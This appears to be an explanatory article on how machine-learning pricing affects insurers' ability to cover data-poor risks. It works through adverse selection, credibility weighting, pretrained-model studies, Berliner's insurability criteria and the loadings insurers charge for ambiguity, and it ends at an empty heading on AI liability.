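# Machine-learning underwriting and the insurability of data-poor risks

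## How insurers set a price and what machine learning changes

Insurance swaps an uncertain loss for a certain payment. *Loss Data Analytics* (Amin, Antonio, Beirlant and colleagues, 2018), an open textbook for actuaries (the specialists who estimate insurance losses), describes the simplest case. At the start of a period, usually six months or a year, the customer pays a known premium. At the end, the insurer pays for any loss that occurred, an amount neither side knew in advance. Car, home and contents insurance works this way. Life insurance usually runs for many years, and the contract often fixes the payout.

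An insurer has to set its price before it knows its costs, so it bases the price on a prediction. Over the past decade, insurers have begun to make that prediction with far more information about each customer and with machine learning, meaning flexible statistical models whose form is largely learned from the data. This has raised the worry that as insurers learn more about the people they can measure well, they may charge more to cover the people and activities they know little about, or stop covering them.

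### What goes into a premium

A premium is based on the expected loss, the average claim cost an insurer predicts for a policy over its term. Suppose a home has a 2% chance of one claim in a year, and such a claim costs $10,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000, or $200. The insurer has to charge more than $200 because it also has to pay its staff, hold capital against a bad year, allow for the chance that the 2% is wrong, and earn a profit. The extra amount is called the loading. With a loading of $50, the customer pays $250.

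The homeowner will lose either nothing or $10,000. An insurer with 10,000 such policies expects 200 claims and will usually see between about 170 and 230, provided that the losses are independent, which they are not in a hurricane. Selling many policies therefore makes the insurer's total payout fairly predictable, even though each customer's loss is uncertain.

An insurer cannot observe the 2%, so it estimates the figure from the past claims of similar customers. To do this, it sorts people into risk classes, which are groups of policyholders whom it treats as having similar risk and charges by the same rule. Wood-frame houses near a fire hydrant might form one class, and drivers under a certain age another. The members of a class are never quite alike, so a class price involves some pooling, which means charging people of different risk the same price, so that lower risks help pay for higher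 ones. Many writers also use "pooling" for the spreading of luck across many policies. Insuring 10,000 identical homes would spread luck without any pooling in the first sense.

Pooling exposes an insurer to adverse selection, which happens when it attracts worse risks than its price assumes because customers or rival insurers know something it does not. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 homeowners, half with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim and half with a 3% chance. If it cannot tell them apart, it charges everyone $250, of which $200 is for claims. The safer owners have an expected loss of only $100. If 250 of them cancel because the cover is too expensive, the average expected loss among the remaining 750 rises to about $233, leaving the insurer about $33 short on each policy. A rival able to tell the groups apart could draw the safer owners away faster by offering them $150.

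Competition is a large part of why insurers classify risks. Barry and Charpentier (2022) point out in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that without it, a single price for everyone would be enough. Once one insurer starts to pick out the low-risk customers, the others lose money until they do the same.

Underwriting is the decision whether to offer cover, and pricing is the decision what to charge for it. An insurer can respond to a risk it dislikes by charging more or by refusing cover. An American case shows how the two are connected. In 1884 Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge black customers more than white ones. Barry and Charpentier recount that Frederick Hoffman, supported by the insurer Prudential, argued in 1896 that equal prices would be statistically unfair and that refusing black applicants was the only way to comply. Refusal made them uninsurable, meaning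 they could not get cover at any price that an insurer would offer and they would pay. "Granular underwriting" means sorting applicants into many small risk classes, in the limit one per person or property, whether the insurer uses the classes to set prices or to turn people away.

### From rating tables to boosted trees

The oldest method is a table. An actuary picks a few characteristics, sorts past policies by them and averages the claims in each cell. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of cells, so most soon hold too few claims to give a reliable average. The generalised linear model (GLM), which became the standard tool, gets round this by estimating the effect of each characteristic across all policies at once. In its usual pricing form, it produces a base figure and a set of multipliers. If the base expected loss for a car is $300, with a multiplier of 1.5 for drivers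 under 25 and 1.2 for city addresses, a young city driver's expected loss is $300 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $540. The calculation is easy to follow, but if young city drivers have higher losses than the two multipliers imply, an actuary has to suspect this and add a term for the combination.

Gradient boosting removes that step. A decision tree splits policies by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one figure for each final group. Boosting fits hundreds of small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. The fitting process finds combinations of characteristics, so nobody has to propose them. Neural networks are similarly flexible. They use layers of weighted sums and adjust the weights until the predictions closely match past claims. Premiums from either method are harder to explain to a customer because they don't come from a short list of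 multipliers.

The inputs have changed as well. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, surveys sources that older pricing models could hardly use:

- Text, such as an inspection report from which a language model can extract roof age or building material.
- Images, for instance a photograph showing a worn roof or a large tree within falling distance of the house.
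- Sensors, including driving monitors in cars, wearable devices and household leak detectors.
- Location data, with satellite images that can distinguish slope, vegetation and drainage between two houses in the same postal code.

An insurer can use a picture in a pricing formula by running it through a model that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. In a 2024 study that the survey describes, Blier-Wong and co-workers did this with street-view photographs and fed the numbers into GLMs, which improved predictions of how often homes would claim for sewer backup and water damage. The GLMs were traditional pricing models, and the gain came from the new input. Blier-Wong also expects models trained on broad outside data to reduce the claims experience an insurer needs, which matters for risks with few past claims.

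### How far insurers have gone by 2026

The evidence on adoption comes mostly from professional bodies and general surveys of AI, so it shows the direction of change better than its extent. In 2022, Barry and Charpentier cited studies which found that pricing models had not changed significantly and that new products had not got beyond pilots. In June 2026, however, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK professional body, wrote to a House of Lords committee that insurers had moved over the previous decade from GLMs towards machine learning such as gradient boosting, with generally better predictions and less transparency.

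The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the IFoA added that the process around the models had not fundamentally changed. Insurers still build a model on historical data, have independent reviewers validate it, approve it, and refresh it periodically. Pricing by systems that adapt on their own appeared relatively limited. In an earlier response to a regulatory review, IFoA (2026) described refined risk assessment in insurance pricing as "already quite embedded". The same document cites a Bank of England finding that 75% of financial firms use AI, but that figure covers every purpose and every kind of financial firm, so it is weak evidence of how insurers set premiums.

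Insurers' use of machine learning also differs by type of insurance. For *Can AI really weaken traditional risk pooling?*, Garlick interviewed Adam Pichon of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells data and analytics to insurers. Pichon said that in car insurance, where computers already do most of the underwriting, the new methods let insurers fit models faster and predict better. In commercial and specialist insurance, people still do much of the work by hand, and AI mainly helps them find and summarise information. An unusual business is more likely to buy this kind of cover, which still depends a good deal on human judgement.

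Green (2026), in *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling*, reports that US industry leaders say the data now exist to price at something near the individual level. They include the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members hold roughly two-thirds of the US property and casualty market. Judson Boomhower, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, who has studied how large insurers price wildfire risk, found wide variation. Some firms have very fine price schedules, while others keep broad categories and manage the resulting adverse selection through underwriting. Boomhower attributes the difference as much to cost as to capability. A granular schedule is "not at all free", and in states with strict review an insurer must also bear the burden of getting its pricing method approved. Finer pricing gives owners a stronger incentive to reduce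 risk, since replacing a bad roof can lower the premium, but in Boomhower's account the market loses some risk pooling.

Regulators are still learning how insurers use AI. California's insurance department was still asking companies about it in November, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, planned a review of AI in underwriting and claims for 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Insurers' internal controls also have gaps. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports exploratory research by MIT and the Society of Actuaries, in which governance rules that firms wrote for models that give the same answer every time fit generative AI badly.

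### The claim and the people who dispute it

The worry about risks with little data is an argument in four steps:

1. Finer models let insurers separate known good risks from everybody else.
2. Whoever insurers cannot measure stays behind with the rest.
3. The price for that remaining group rises.
4. In the end no insurer offers it cover.

The homeowners from the earlier example show how the first three steps work. Suppose 400 of the 500 safer owners have records that prove they are safe, and the insurer now charges them $150. That leaves 100 safe owners without records in a class with 500 riskier ones. The average expected loss in this class is about $267, so with the same $50 loading the premium is $317. A safe owner without records used to pay $250 and now pays $317, although the house is no riskier than before. The riskier owners also pay $317, but they would pay $350 if the insurer could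 identify them, so they benefit from the lack of data that raises the safe owners' premium. Step four does not follow from this arithmetic, because the insurer still offers cover at $317. Cover disappears only if enough customers leave or insurers decide to refuse customers rather than quote a price. Any of the four steps could fail, and the following sections test them one at a time.

Regulators have been the most prominent in warning that personalised insurance could exclude people from risk pooling. In February 2022 Sheldon Mills, then an executive director of the FCA, told British MPs that such exclusion was a concern, though not yet a major risk (Thomas, 2022, *FCA concerned personalisation of insurance will exclude people from risk pooling*). In September 2024 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that highly personalised insurance could benefit many customers and leave some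 "uninsurable" (Health & Protection, *‘AI-enabled hyper-personalisation’ could make people ‘uninsurable’*). Mills later led a review for the FCA, and *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) records that several of its 140 respondents feared that pooling would erode, making insurance less affordable or accessible for higher-risk consumers. These are forecasts and fears, and neither Rathi's speech nor the review's summary of responses gives a figure for people who have lost cover.

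Most of these statements concern people whom insurers know to be high risks, not people about whom insurers know little. Statements from professional and consumer bodies come closer to the second group. At a 2024 round table held by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, participants suggested that people without access to technology might become uninsurable, as might less healthy people. *Hidden risks of being poor*, a joint report by the IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, and Fair By Design, contrasts pooled with individualised risk. Fair By Design campaigns against the extra costs that poor households pay. The IFoA told the Lords that fully risk-based prices could make some cover unaffordable or unavailable, above all for natural catastrophes. It did not think this was necessarily a market failure, and it prefers targeted schemes to broad limits on pricing.

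Others in and around the insurance industry dispute this worry. An article in the trade magazine Insurance Times argued that insurers charged shared prices only because they had poor information, and that their principle had always been to price as accurately as the methods of the day allowed. Insurance Europe (2025), the federation of European insurance associations, denies that finer assessment ends pooling, arguing that insurers have always pooled risks of different sizes and charged them different premiums. Pichon adds that limited data restrict how finely a model can divide people, and that a large share of claims is random.

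Part of this dispute comes from the two meanings of "pooling". Barry and Charpentier give a formula that separates them. Let Y be the yearly loss on a policy picked at random, and Θ a complete description of its risk. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ]).

The first term on the right is luck, which the insurer bears. The second is the variation in expected loss between customers, which they bear through their premiums under perfect classification. For the 1,000 homeowners with 1% and 3% risks, the total variance is 1,960,000 (in squared dollars), and the second term makes up only 10,000 of it, or about 0.5%. Pichon is right that nearly all the randomness would stay with the insurer even if its model were perfect. Yet perfect classification would raise the riskier owners' premiums from $250 to $350 and lower the safer owners' premiums to $150.

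The insurance industry's own account supports part of the worry about missing data. Insurance Europe writes that an insurer without enough data to assess a risk has to raise premiums to compensate for the uncertainty, which drives away low-risk customers and raises premiums again for those who remain. It uses this to argue that insurers should be allowed to collect more data, but the same thing would happen to any group whose risk remains hard to measure even with more data.

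## What it means for a risk to be data-poor

A risk is data-poor when an insurer has too little relevant information to estimate its expected loss closely. The data may not exist yet, may be missing for only one person, or may be held by the customer or a rival insurer, and prices respond differently in each case. Insurance Europe argues that an insurer without enough data has to charge more, but does not distinguish between these cases.

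### Who lacks the data

An activity can be data-poor because nobody has done it for long enough to produce claims. Driverless taxis are an example. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) uses 648 crashes that the taxi operator Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo's cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities over that time. An insurer that wants to cover the same cars in Boston has no Boston crashes to count, and it can't buy the missing claims because they haven't happened. Waymo also keeps changing the driving software, so crashes under an old version are an imperfect guide to the cars now on the road.

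A person can have a thin file, a personal record with too few entries to score reliably, even when insurers know the activity well. France rates drivers on a bonus-malus scale, which rewards claim-free driving and penalises claims. New drivers start at 100, on a range from 50 to 230. That starting score gives insurers no information about the individual driver, but they have the records of many earlier beginners.

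Other people have a history but don't share it. Some drivers, for example, decline telematics, the devices, apps or built-in car systems that record how a person drives. Their driving could be measured as well as anyone's, and their refusal may itself be informative. Blier-Wong cites research in which lower-risk policyholders were more likely to join telematics programmes, and warns that a model trained on volunteers may not transfer to people who don't join.

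An insurer can also lack data that its rivals have. In one of Blier-Wong's examples, a competitor whose image model can tell worn roofs from sound ones draws away the insurer's customers with sound roofs. These risks are not themselves data-poor, since anyone with the right pictures and software can assess the roofs.

Treating these cases as the same leads to the wrong remedy. Letting insurers collect more data, as Insurance Europe wants, would help the insurer with poor roof information and might help with the driver who declines monitoring. It would do nothing for driverless taxis in Boston, and little for the new driver, who needs a fair comparison group and a few years on the road. The cases can also overlap, as when a new driver refuses telematics.

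### Weighing a short record against an average

Actuaries have long had a method for short records, called credibility theory. Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, trace its modern form to papers by Bühlmann in 1967 and by Bühlmann and Straub in 1970. The method blends a risk's own claims record with the average of a wider group:

price = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average, with Z = n/(n + k).

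Z is the credibility, a weight from 0 to 1. The exposure n is the amount of experience behind the record, in years, miles or people insured. The constant k is the variance within risks, which reflects luck, divided by the variance between them, which reflects true differences between customers. Barry and Charpentier's formula separates the same two terms. When luck accounts for most of the variation, k is large and a short record gets little weight. A record with exposure equal to k gets a weight of one half.

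The formula comes from minimising expected squared error. Let s² be the variance within a risk for one year of exposure, and a the variance between risks. The expected squared error in estimating a risk's true claim rate is s²/n using its own n-year record and a using the group average. A blend that gives weight Z to the record has an expected squared error of Z²s²/n + (1 − Z)²a. This is smallest at Z = a/(a + s²/n), which equals n/(n + k) when k = s²/a.

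Suppose a group of company car fleets averages 0.10 claims per vehicle a year, with k = 40. If claims arrive at random at a steady rate, the variance of a vehicle's yearly claim count is about 0.10, so k = 40 implies a variance between fleets of 0.10/40 = 0.0025. The fleets' true claim rates then typically differ from the average by about 0.05.

| Fleet's own record | Own rate | Z | Price, in claims per vehicle-year |
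|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 claims in 10 vehicle-years | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 claims in 10 vehicle-years | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 120 claims in 400 vehicle-years | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.28 |

The last two fleets have the same claim rate, yet the larger one pays twice as much per vehicle because bad luck can't explain its record. Before any extra charge for uncertainty, thin data pulls a price towards the average, so a safe fleet with no record pays too much, a dangerous one pays too little, and the errors cancel across the group. The safe homeowners without records in the earlier example paid more because the average for their class had risen, not because their own data had become thinner.

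Across Jang's four cities, the estimates move in both directions. Waymo reported 10.15 crashes per million miles in Austin and 2.90 in Phoenix, against 5.59 overall. Austin had only 7.3 million miles, so its own rate gets a weight of 0.12 and its estimate falls to 6.12. Phoenix had 46.6 million miles, so its own rate gets a weight of 0.46 and its estimate rises to 4.37. These weights imply a k of about 56 million miles, more than Waymo had driven in any of the four cities during the period. Reported crashes are not liability claims, so an insurer would still have to convert these figures before setting a price.

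*Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) shows what happens to small groups in life insurance without the weighting. It uses death claims from 2014 to 2022 under the group policies of a large European insurer, sorted into 84 economic sectors. People of working age rarely die, and the median sector had only about 1.8 expected deaths a year. In a sector with 0.6 expected deaths a year, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is zero in a year with no deaths and about 1.7 in a year with one.

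The researchers first sorted the sectors into five price groups on their raw ratios, using a standard clustering algorithm. Small and medium-sized sectors filled the best and worst groups, and one death could move a sector from the best to the worst. When the researchers added credibility weights, small sectors moved close to the average, and the extreme groups consisted mainly of large sectors. With these weights, a sector's price factor changed by 7.2% a year on average, compared with 14.5% to 16.6% in the two unweighted versions. Nearly a quarter of the yearly changes were still 10% or more, which van Rijn and colleagues call problematic in practice. They judged the methods on stability and plausibility, so the study doesn't show how well the weighted prices predicted later deaths. It does show that prices for small groups are volatile and can be too low as easily as too high.

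### When the average is the wrong one

Moving a price towards an average helps only if the average comes from a suitable group. Waymo's cities other than Phoenix had a combined rate of about 7.4 crashes per million miles. An insurer that applied this rate to Phoenix would have expected about 345 crashes over the period, but Waymo reported 134. Applying the other three cities' combined rate to Austin would have underestimated its crashes, with about 38 expected and 74 reported. Thin data raises a newcomer's price when the only comparison group is riskier than the newcomer.

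Jang tested this by predicting each city from the other three. He scored each model by log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model made the actual result. Values closer to zero are better. A model with a single pool for all cities scored −133 in total, while models that let cities differ scored between −28 and −30.

In other cases there is no close match to borrow from. Jang also made forecasts for three cities where the model had no local crashes. For Denver, which resembles both Austin and Phoenix, the 95% range ran from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. For Miami it ran from 0.05 to 11.3, so the top was about 250 times the bottom. The central forecasts for all three cities were less than half the rate in Phoenix, which had the lowest rate of the four observed cities, so they are better evidence of how uncertainty varies than of what to charge. New data would also change the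 wider forecast more. Three crashes in the first million miles would raise the central estimate for Miami from 0.68 to 2.13, but for Denver only from 0.98 to 1.76.

The constant k must also be estimated, and an insurer needs several comparable risks to estimate how much they differ. Four cities are very few for this purpose. Jang built a measure of how similar two cities are in their roads, population and past crashes, to decide which city to borrow data from. A model using this measure predicted no better than one that treated all cities as equally similar. Simulations suggested that about twelve cities would be needed to reliably detect the measure's advantage over a simpler measure of similarity.

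Credibility weighting also assumes that an insurer can learn nothing from a missing record. That is reasonable for a new driver but can be wrong for a driver who declines telematics. If careful drivers accept monitoring more often, the people who decline are worse than average as a group, and moving their price towards the average for all drivers undercharges them. An insurer that notices will raise the price for everyone who declines, including careful drivers who dislike being tracked. The insurer with poor roof data has another problem, because its past average understates the cost of its remaining customers as owners of sound roofs leave for a rival.

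### Borrowing strength inside a model

The same difficulty arises when a machine-learning model estimates many effects from few claims. A common answer is regularisation, which penalises large effects during fitting. In a simple case, this gives exactly the credibility formula. If each fleet has its own effect b on top of the group average m, and x is the fleet's own claim rate, then choosing b to minimise n(x − m − b)² + kb² gives b = Z(x − m), with the same Z = n/(n + k) as before. When n is small, the penalty keeps b near zero and the price near the average.

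Hierarchical models apply this at several levels at once. Jang's model has separate effects for the city, the software version and the combination of the two, and pulls each towards zero unless the crash data support a larger value. With only the city effects, it reduces approximately to Bühlmann and Straub's formula. Statisticians call the approach partial pooling, because the estimates fall between one rate for everybody and a separate rate for each risk. Pooling here means sharing information between estimates, which an insurer can do while still charging every customer a different price.

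Such a model can fail to account for a customer's long history. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) points out that a standard model of this kind estimates an effect only for accounts in its training data. If a new business client arrives with years of loss records, the insurer can't weight those records without refitting the model. The paper proposes a formula that sets the weight from the client's own exposure. It also says one reason the older method survives in commercial insurance is that anyone can check a single named weight for each account.

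More detailed data can help insurers price a group with a short record. US health insurers price employers' plans by blending each employer's past costs with a rate for the wider population. They measure the credibility of an employer's record in member-months, so 1,000 members over 6 months count the same as 200 members over 30. In *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans*, Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues (2020) instead predicted each member's costs from medical claims with boosted trees, then combined the predictions for each employer.

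Across 648 employers, the researchers' predictions had an average error 20% lower than that of the insurer's model, though the insurer's model did slightly better on one measure of ranking employers by cost. The reduction in error was largest for employers with up to 500 members or with less than eight months of claims. These employers were data-poor only as groups, since the insurer already held their employees' diagnoses and prescriptions. The researchers worked for Lumiata, an analytics company with a commercial interest in the result.

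### Pretrained models as a substitute for claims

A pretrained model borrows from data much less closely related to the risk, since it learns general patterns from text, images or tables before it receives any of the insurer's claims data. Padayachy and colleagues combine this idea with credibility. To price a new policy, their neural network looks up recent claims from similar policies. They report that it can price a policy with a category absent from its training data, such as a newly launched car model.

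Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) report the clearest small-sample test in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*. They turned the nine recorded facts about each French motor policy into a short text description and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. They then compressed the embedding and fed it into an ordinary GLM. The portfolio's claim rate was 10.07% a year, almost the same as in the fleet example. They trained on samples of different sizes and always tested on the same 100,000 policies. They measured error by Poisson deviance, for which lower is better.

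| Policies used for training | Conventional GLM | Best embedding version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.208 | 0.359 |
| 2,000 | 0.496 | 0.324 |
| 10,000 | 0.337 | 0.318 |
| 500,000 | 0.321 | 0.312 |

The gap is very wide at 500 policies and nearly closes as data accumulate. Part of the gain at 500 policies has little to do with language. At this portfolio's claim rate, 500 policies contain about 27 claims, from which the conventional GLM estimated 48 coefficients without a penalty. The embeddings did well at that size when compressed to 12 numbers, but with 48 numbers, two of the four language models did worse than the conventional GLM and a third gave no usable result. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko consider the gain consistent with regularisation. An actuary with 27 claims would probably fit a much simpler GLM or use a credibility-weighted average, and the comparison includes neither.

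The test also made data scarce in a familiar line of business. General text contains a lot about cars, young drivers and French regions, so the result is more relevant to an insurer entering an established market than to one covering an activity nobody has insured before. A weakness of the method is that adding an irrelevant line to the description changed the predicted claim rate at least as much as adding a demographic term did.

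Another type of pretrained model works directly on tables. TabPFN, for example, learns from millions of artificial datasets and then predicts from a new table without being fitted to it. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) calls the approach promising because many portfolios and niche types of cover have little data.

Evidence from insurance gives the idea only limited support. In *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*, Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026) tested two versions of TabPFN on French and Belgian motor policies. A GLM predicted the number of claims better than either version in both countries. TabPFN was competitive in predicting the size of claims, where data are scarcer, though each training set still had about 15,000 to 20,000 policies with claims. In the tests on claim numbers, the GLM always had the full training data, even when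 TabPFN received only 2,000 policies, so the study doesn't show which would do better if both had few.

Blier-Wong identifies limits that matter most for unusual risks. An image model trained mainly on houses may describe industrial buildings badly, and one that can't recognise damage on an unfamiliar type of roof leaves the pricing model without necessary information. Regions and languages that are rare in the training data raise the same problem. A small portfolio may have too few claims to correct such errors, and average accuracy can improve while they persist for particular policyholders. The errors can also fall unevenly on social groups. Outside data is therefore likely to help least with customers who are rare both in that data and in the insurer's own.

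Large losses are harder still, because they are rare in any one insurer's records. An embedding may extract more information from the description of an existing claim, but as Blier-Wong writes, "it does not supply another observed large loss". Other insurers' records can add real large losses, and physical simulations can add artificial ones, though these are only as good as the assumptions behind them. For an activity with no claims anywhere, an insurer must rely on simulation, analogy and judgement.

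## What makes a risk uninsurable: the case of new activities

An insurer that has only simulation, analogy and judgement to go on can still name a price. Some do, some name a price that few customers will pay, and some decline. People call most of these outcomes "uninsurable", but they leave the customer in quite different positions:

- The insurer sells full cover at a price far above its best estimate of the expected loss.
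- The insurer caps the cover, paying only up to a limit well below the possible loss.
- The insurer excludes one cause of loss from a policy that otherwise stays in force.
- The insurer refuses certain applicants while selling the same policy to others.
- No insurer sells the cover to anybody.

A business is uninsurable if no insurer will cover it or if it can't afford the premiums on offer. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, summarise evidence that insurers who are unsure of the probability of a loss raise premiums, limit cover or decline to offer it, so a lack of data can lead to any of these outcomes.

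### Berliner's criteria

The usual checklist for insurability comes from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. An article in *Asia Insurance Review* sorts the checklist's nine criteria into actuarial, market and societal groups.

| Group | Criterion | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness | Losses happen by chance and independently of each other |
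| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The worst case would not ruin the insurer |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Enough similar risks for losses to average out |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Customers know little that the insurer does not, and cover does not make them careless |
| Market | Premium | It pays the insurer's costs and customers can afford it |
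| Market | Cover limits | Customers find them acceptable |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover does not reward harmful conduct |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

None of the nine criteria explicitly requires a long claims history, but without one an insurer can hardly judge the average loss or the right premium. A new activity often has too little exposure because few people do it yet. Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003) note that Berliner treated knowledge of the loss distribution as a precondition for insurance, and ask whether markets can still function without it. The criteria set no thresholds, so they don't settle this question, and two underwriters can apply all nine to the same risk and disagree.

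### When no price will work

An insurer can normally deal with a high risk by charging more. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) seeks to explain why American insurers so often refuse people instead. The four largest US sellers of individual health insurance rejected one in seven applications between 2007 and 2009. Between 12% and 23% of 65-year-olds had conditions that would have ruled them out of long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes. Fewer than 25% of the people insurers would reject entered a nursing home within five years, so they were far from certain to claim. Regulation did not generally stop insurers from charging them more.

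Hendren's explanation is that these applicants know things about their own risk that an insurer can't check. An insurer can see that a woman has had a stroke, but not whether her children will look after her or how hard she will work at physical therapy. If it charges all stroke patients the same price, the lower-risk patients leave and the price keeps rising. This is the same adverse selection as with the homeowners in the first example.

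Hendren derived the exact condition under which this process leaves nothing to sell. Suppose a person with wealth w has a chance p of losing an amount l, and only she knows p. Let u′ be the value to her of one more dollar at a given level of wealth. Any contract that attracts her will also attract everyone in her group with a higher risk. No insurer can then sell any contract without a loss if, for every p below 1,

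u′(w − l)/u′(w) ≤ T(p), where T(p) = [E(P | P ≥ p) / (1 − E(P | P ≥ p))] × [(1 − p)/p].

The left side measures how much more she values a dollar after the loss than if no loss occurs. On the right, E(P | P ≥ p) is the average risk of everyone at least as risky as she is, and T(p) is the markup over her own fair price that she would pay if the premium had to cover that whole group.

In Hendren's simplest example, risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Consider a contract that pays a person $1 if the loss happens and charges her only if it doesn't. If her risk is 0.5, the fair charge is $1. But people at least as risky as she is have an average risk of 0.75, so the insurer must charge $3 to break even on them. The ratio of the two charges, T(0.5), is therefore 3. In general, T(p) = (1 + p)/p, which falls towards 2 as p approaches 1, so every customer would have to pay at least double the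 fair price. Hendren calls this an implicit tax of at least 100%.

To estimate the tax in real markets, Hendren used the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey that asked older people how likely they were to enter a nursing home, become unable to work or die within a certain time, and later recorded what happened. He used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify the people they would have rejected. The survey answers helped predict outcomes even after he controlled for the information available to insurers, and they helped more for the people insurers would have rejected. For people insurers would accept, he could not detect any private information after controlling for what insurers already used in pricing.

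The estimated implicit tax on the rejected group was 82% in long-term care insurance, 66% in disability insurance and 42% in life insurance. Whether taxes this high are prohibitive depends on how much is at stake. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, a person would accept an 82% tax only if the loss would take more than about 45% of her wealth. The threshold is about 40% for disability insurance and 30% for life insurance. The estimates assume that people's beliefs about their own risk are right on average.

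These insurers had plenty of records of stroke patients but didn't know what each applicant knew about herself. If better data or models revealed some of that knowledge, insurers could sell to some of the people they now refuse. Critics of granular underwriting fear the opposite effect.

### The charge for not knowing the odds

With a new activity, the customer may know as little about the risk as the insurer does. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 one-year policies that each pay $100,000 if a loss occurs, and the loss rate is 1%. It expects 100 claims totaling $10 million, or $1,000 per policy. If it knows the rate and the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims (about $1 million).

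Now suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The expected cost is still $10 million, but the actual cost will probably be close to either $2 million or $18 million, and the standard deviation is about $8 million. Selling more policies doesn't solve this. Even with a million policies, the standard deviation would be about 80% of expected claims, compared with 1% if the insurer knew the rate.

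The uncertainty raises the premium because the insurer has to hold capital against it. Suppose the insurer wants to survive all but the worst 1% of years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. It needs about $2.3 million above the expected claims if it knows the rate, which costs $23 per policy, and about $10.7 million if it doesn't, which costs $107 per policy. The premium before expenses rises from $1,023 to $1,107, although the expected loss is the same.

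*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) describes Stone's 1973 argument that insurers limit both their chance of insolvency and the swings in their financial ratios. *Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus Requirements* (Kreps, 1990) derives a charge for risk from the standard deviations of the new contract and of the insurer's existing business, the chance of ruin the insurer accepts, and the return it needs on the extra capital the contract requires.

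How much the uncertain portfolio adds to an insurer's risk depends on its existing business. If the existing business has a standard deviation of $20 million, adding the portfolio raises the total to about $21.5 million when the two are unrelated, but to $28 million when they rise and fall together. A large insurer can therefore take on an unfamiliar risk more cheaply than a specialist can, provided the risk is unrelated to the rest of its business. In Dietz and Walker's model, a more cautious insurer facing conflicting estimates gives more weight to the one that makes ruin most likely. An insurer that considered only the 1.8% rate in the example would charge $111 per policy for capital instead of $107.

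When researchers ask insurance professionals to set prices, the charges for uncertainty are often much larger than this. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed underwriters, who were asked to price cover for an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million leak. They gave these average premiums, which were meant to exclude expenses and profit:

| What the underwriter knew | Premium on an expected loss of $10,000 |
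|---|---|
| Probability and size of the loss | $17,500 |
| Probability, but only a range for the size | $24,400 |
| Size, but experts disagreed on the probability | $27,000 |
| Only a range for the size, and experts disagreed on the probability | $32,300 |

In an earlier survey, actuaries raised their prices for uncertainty much more when losses were linked. They priced a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each costing $100 to repair, with a 1% failure rate. When failures were independent, doubt about that rate raised the median price per part from about $1.05 to $2. When the parts would all fail together or not at all, it raised the price from about $1.22 to $11.11. Each figure comes from at most 22 actuaries. Six others returned their questionnaires but refused to insure the risks, and all six had received versions with uncertain probabilities.

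More recent evidence points the same way but needs careful reading. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 US insurance professionals to each price insurance against $100,000 of flood, hurricane and fire damage. For one hazard, two forecasters agreed that the yearly chance was 1%. For another, they agreed only that it was between 0.5% and 2%, and for the third, one said 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, average premiums were 25% higher when the forecasters agreed on a range and 30% higher when they disagreed.

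Much of this increase could arise without a dislike of uncertainty. An insurer that gives 0.5% and 2% equal weight would estimate the chance at 1.25%, which raises the expected loss by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, and still found that insurers charged more under uncertainty. But the accepted version of their paper gives the expected loss as $1,125, so the check appears to overstate the remaining difference by $125.

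All of these surveys used hypothetical contracts. Kubitza (2017), in *Do consumers benefit from more informed firms?*, estimated loadings from actual prices in the US property and casualty market and found larger loadings in types of insurance with few observations, such as earthquake cover. This is consistent with insurers charging more where data are scarce. But earthquakes also damage many homes at once, so part of that loading may pay for capital that an insurer would need even if it knew the odds exactly.

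In interviews, Kunreuther and colleagues found that reinsurers, who insure other insurers, would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, but might charge more for it. They tended to decline at any price when they suspected that they were missing something important or doubted the information they had been given. That suspicion is close to Hendren's problem, because the customer may know the missing fact. The interviews were preliminary, and the researchers held them because only 9% of reinsurers had answered their questionnaire.

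### Liability for AI systems

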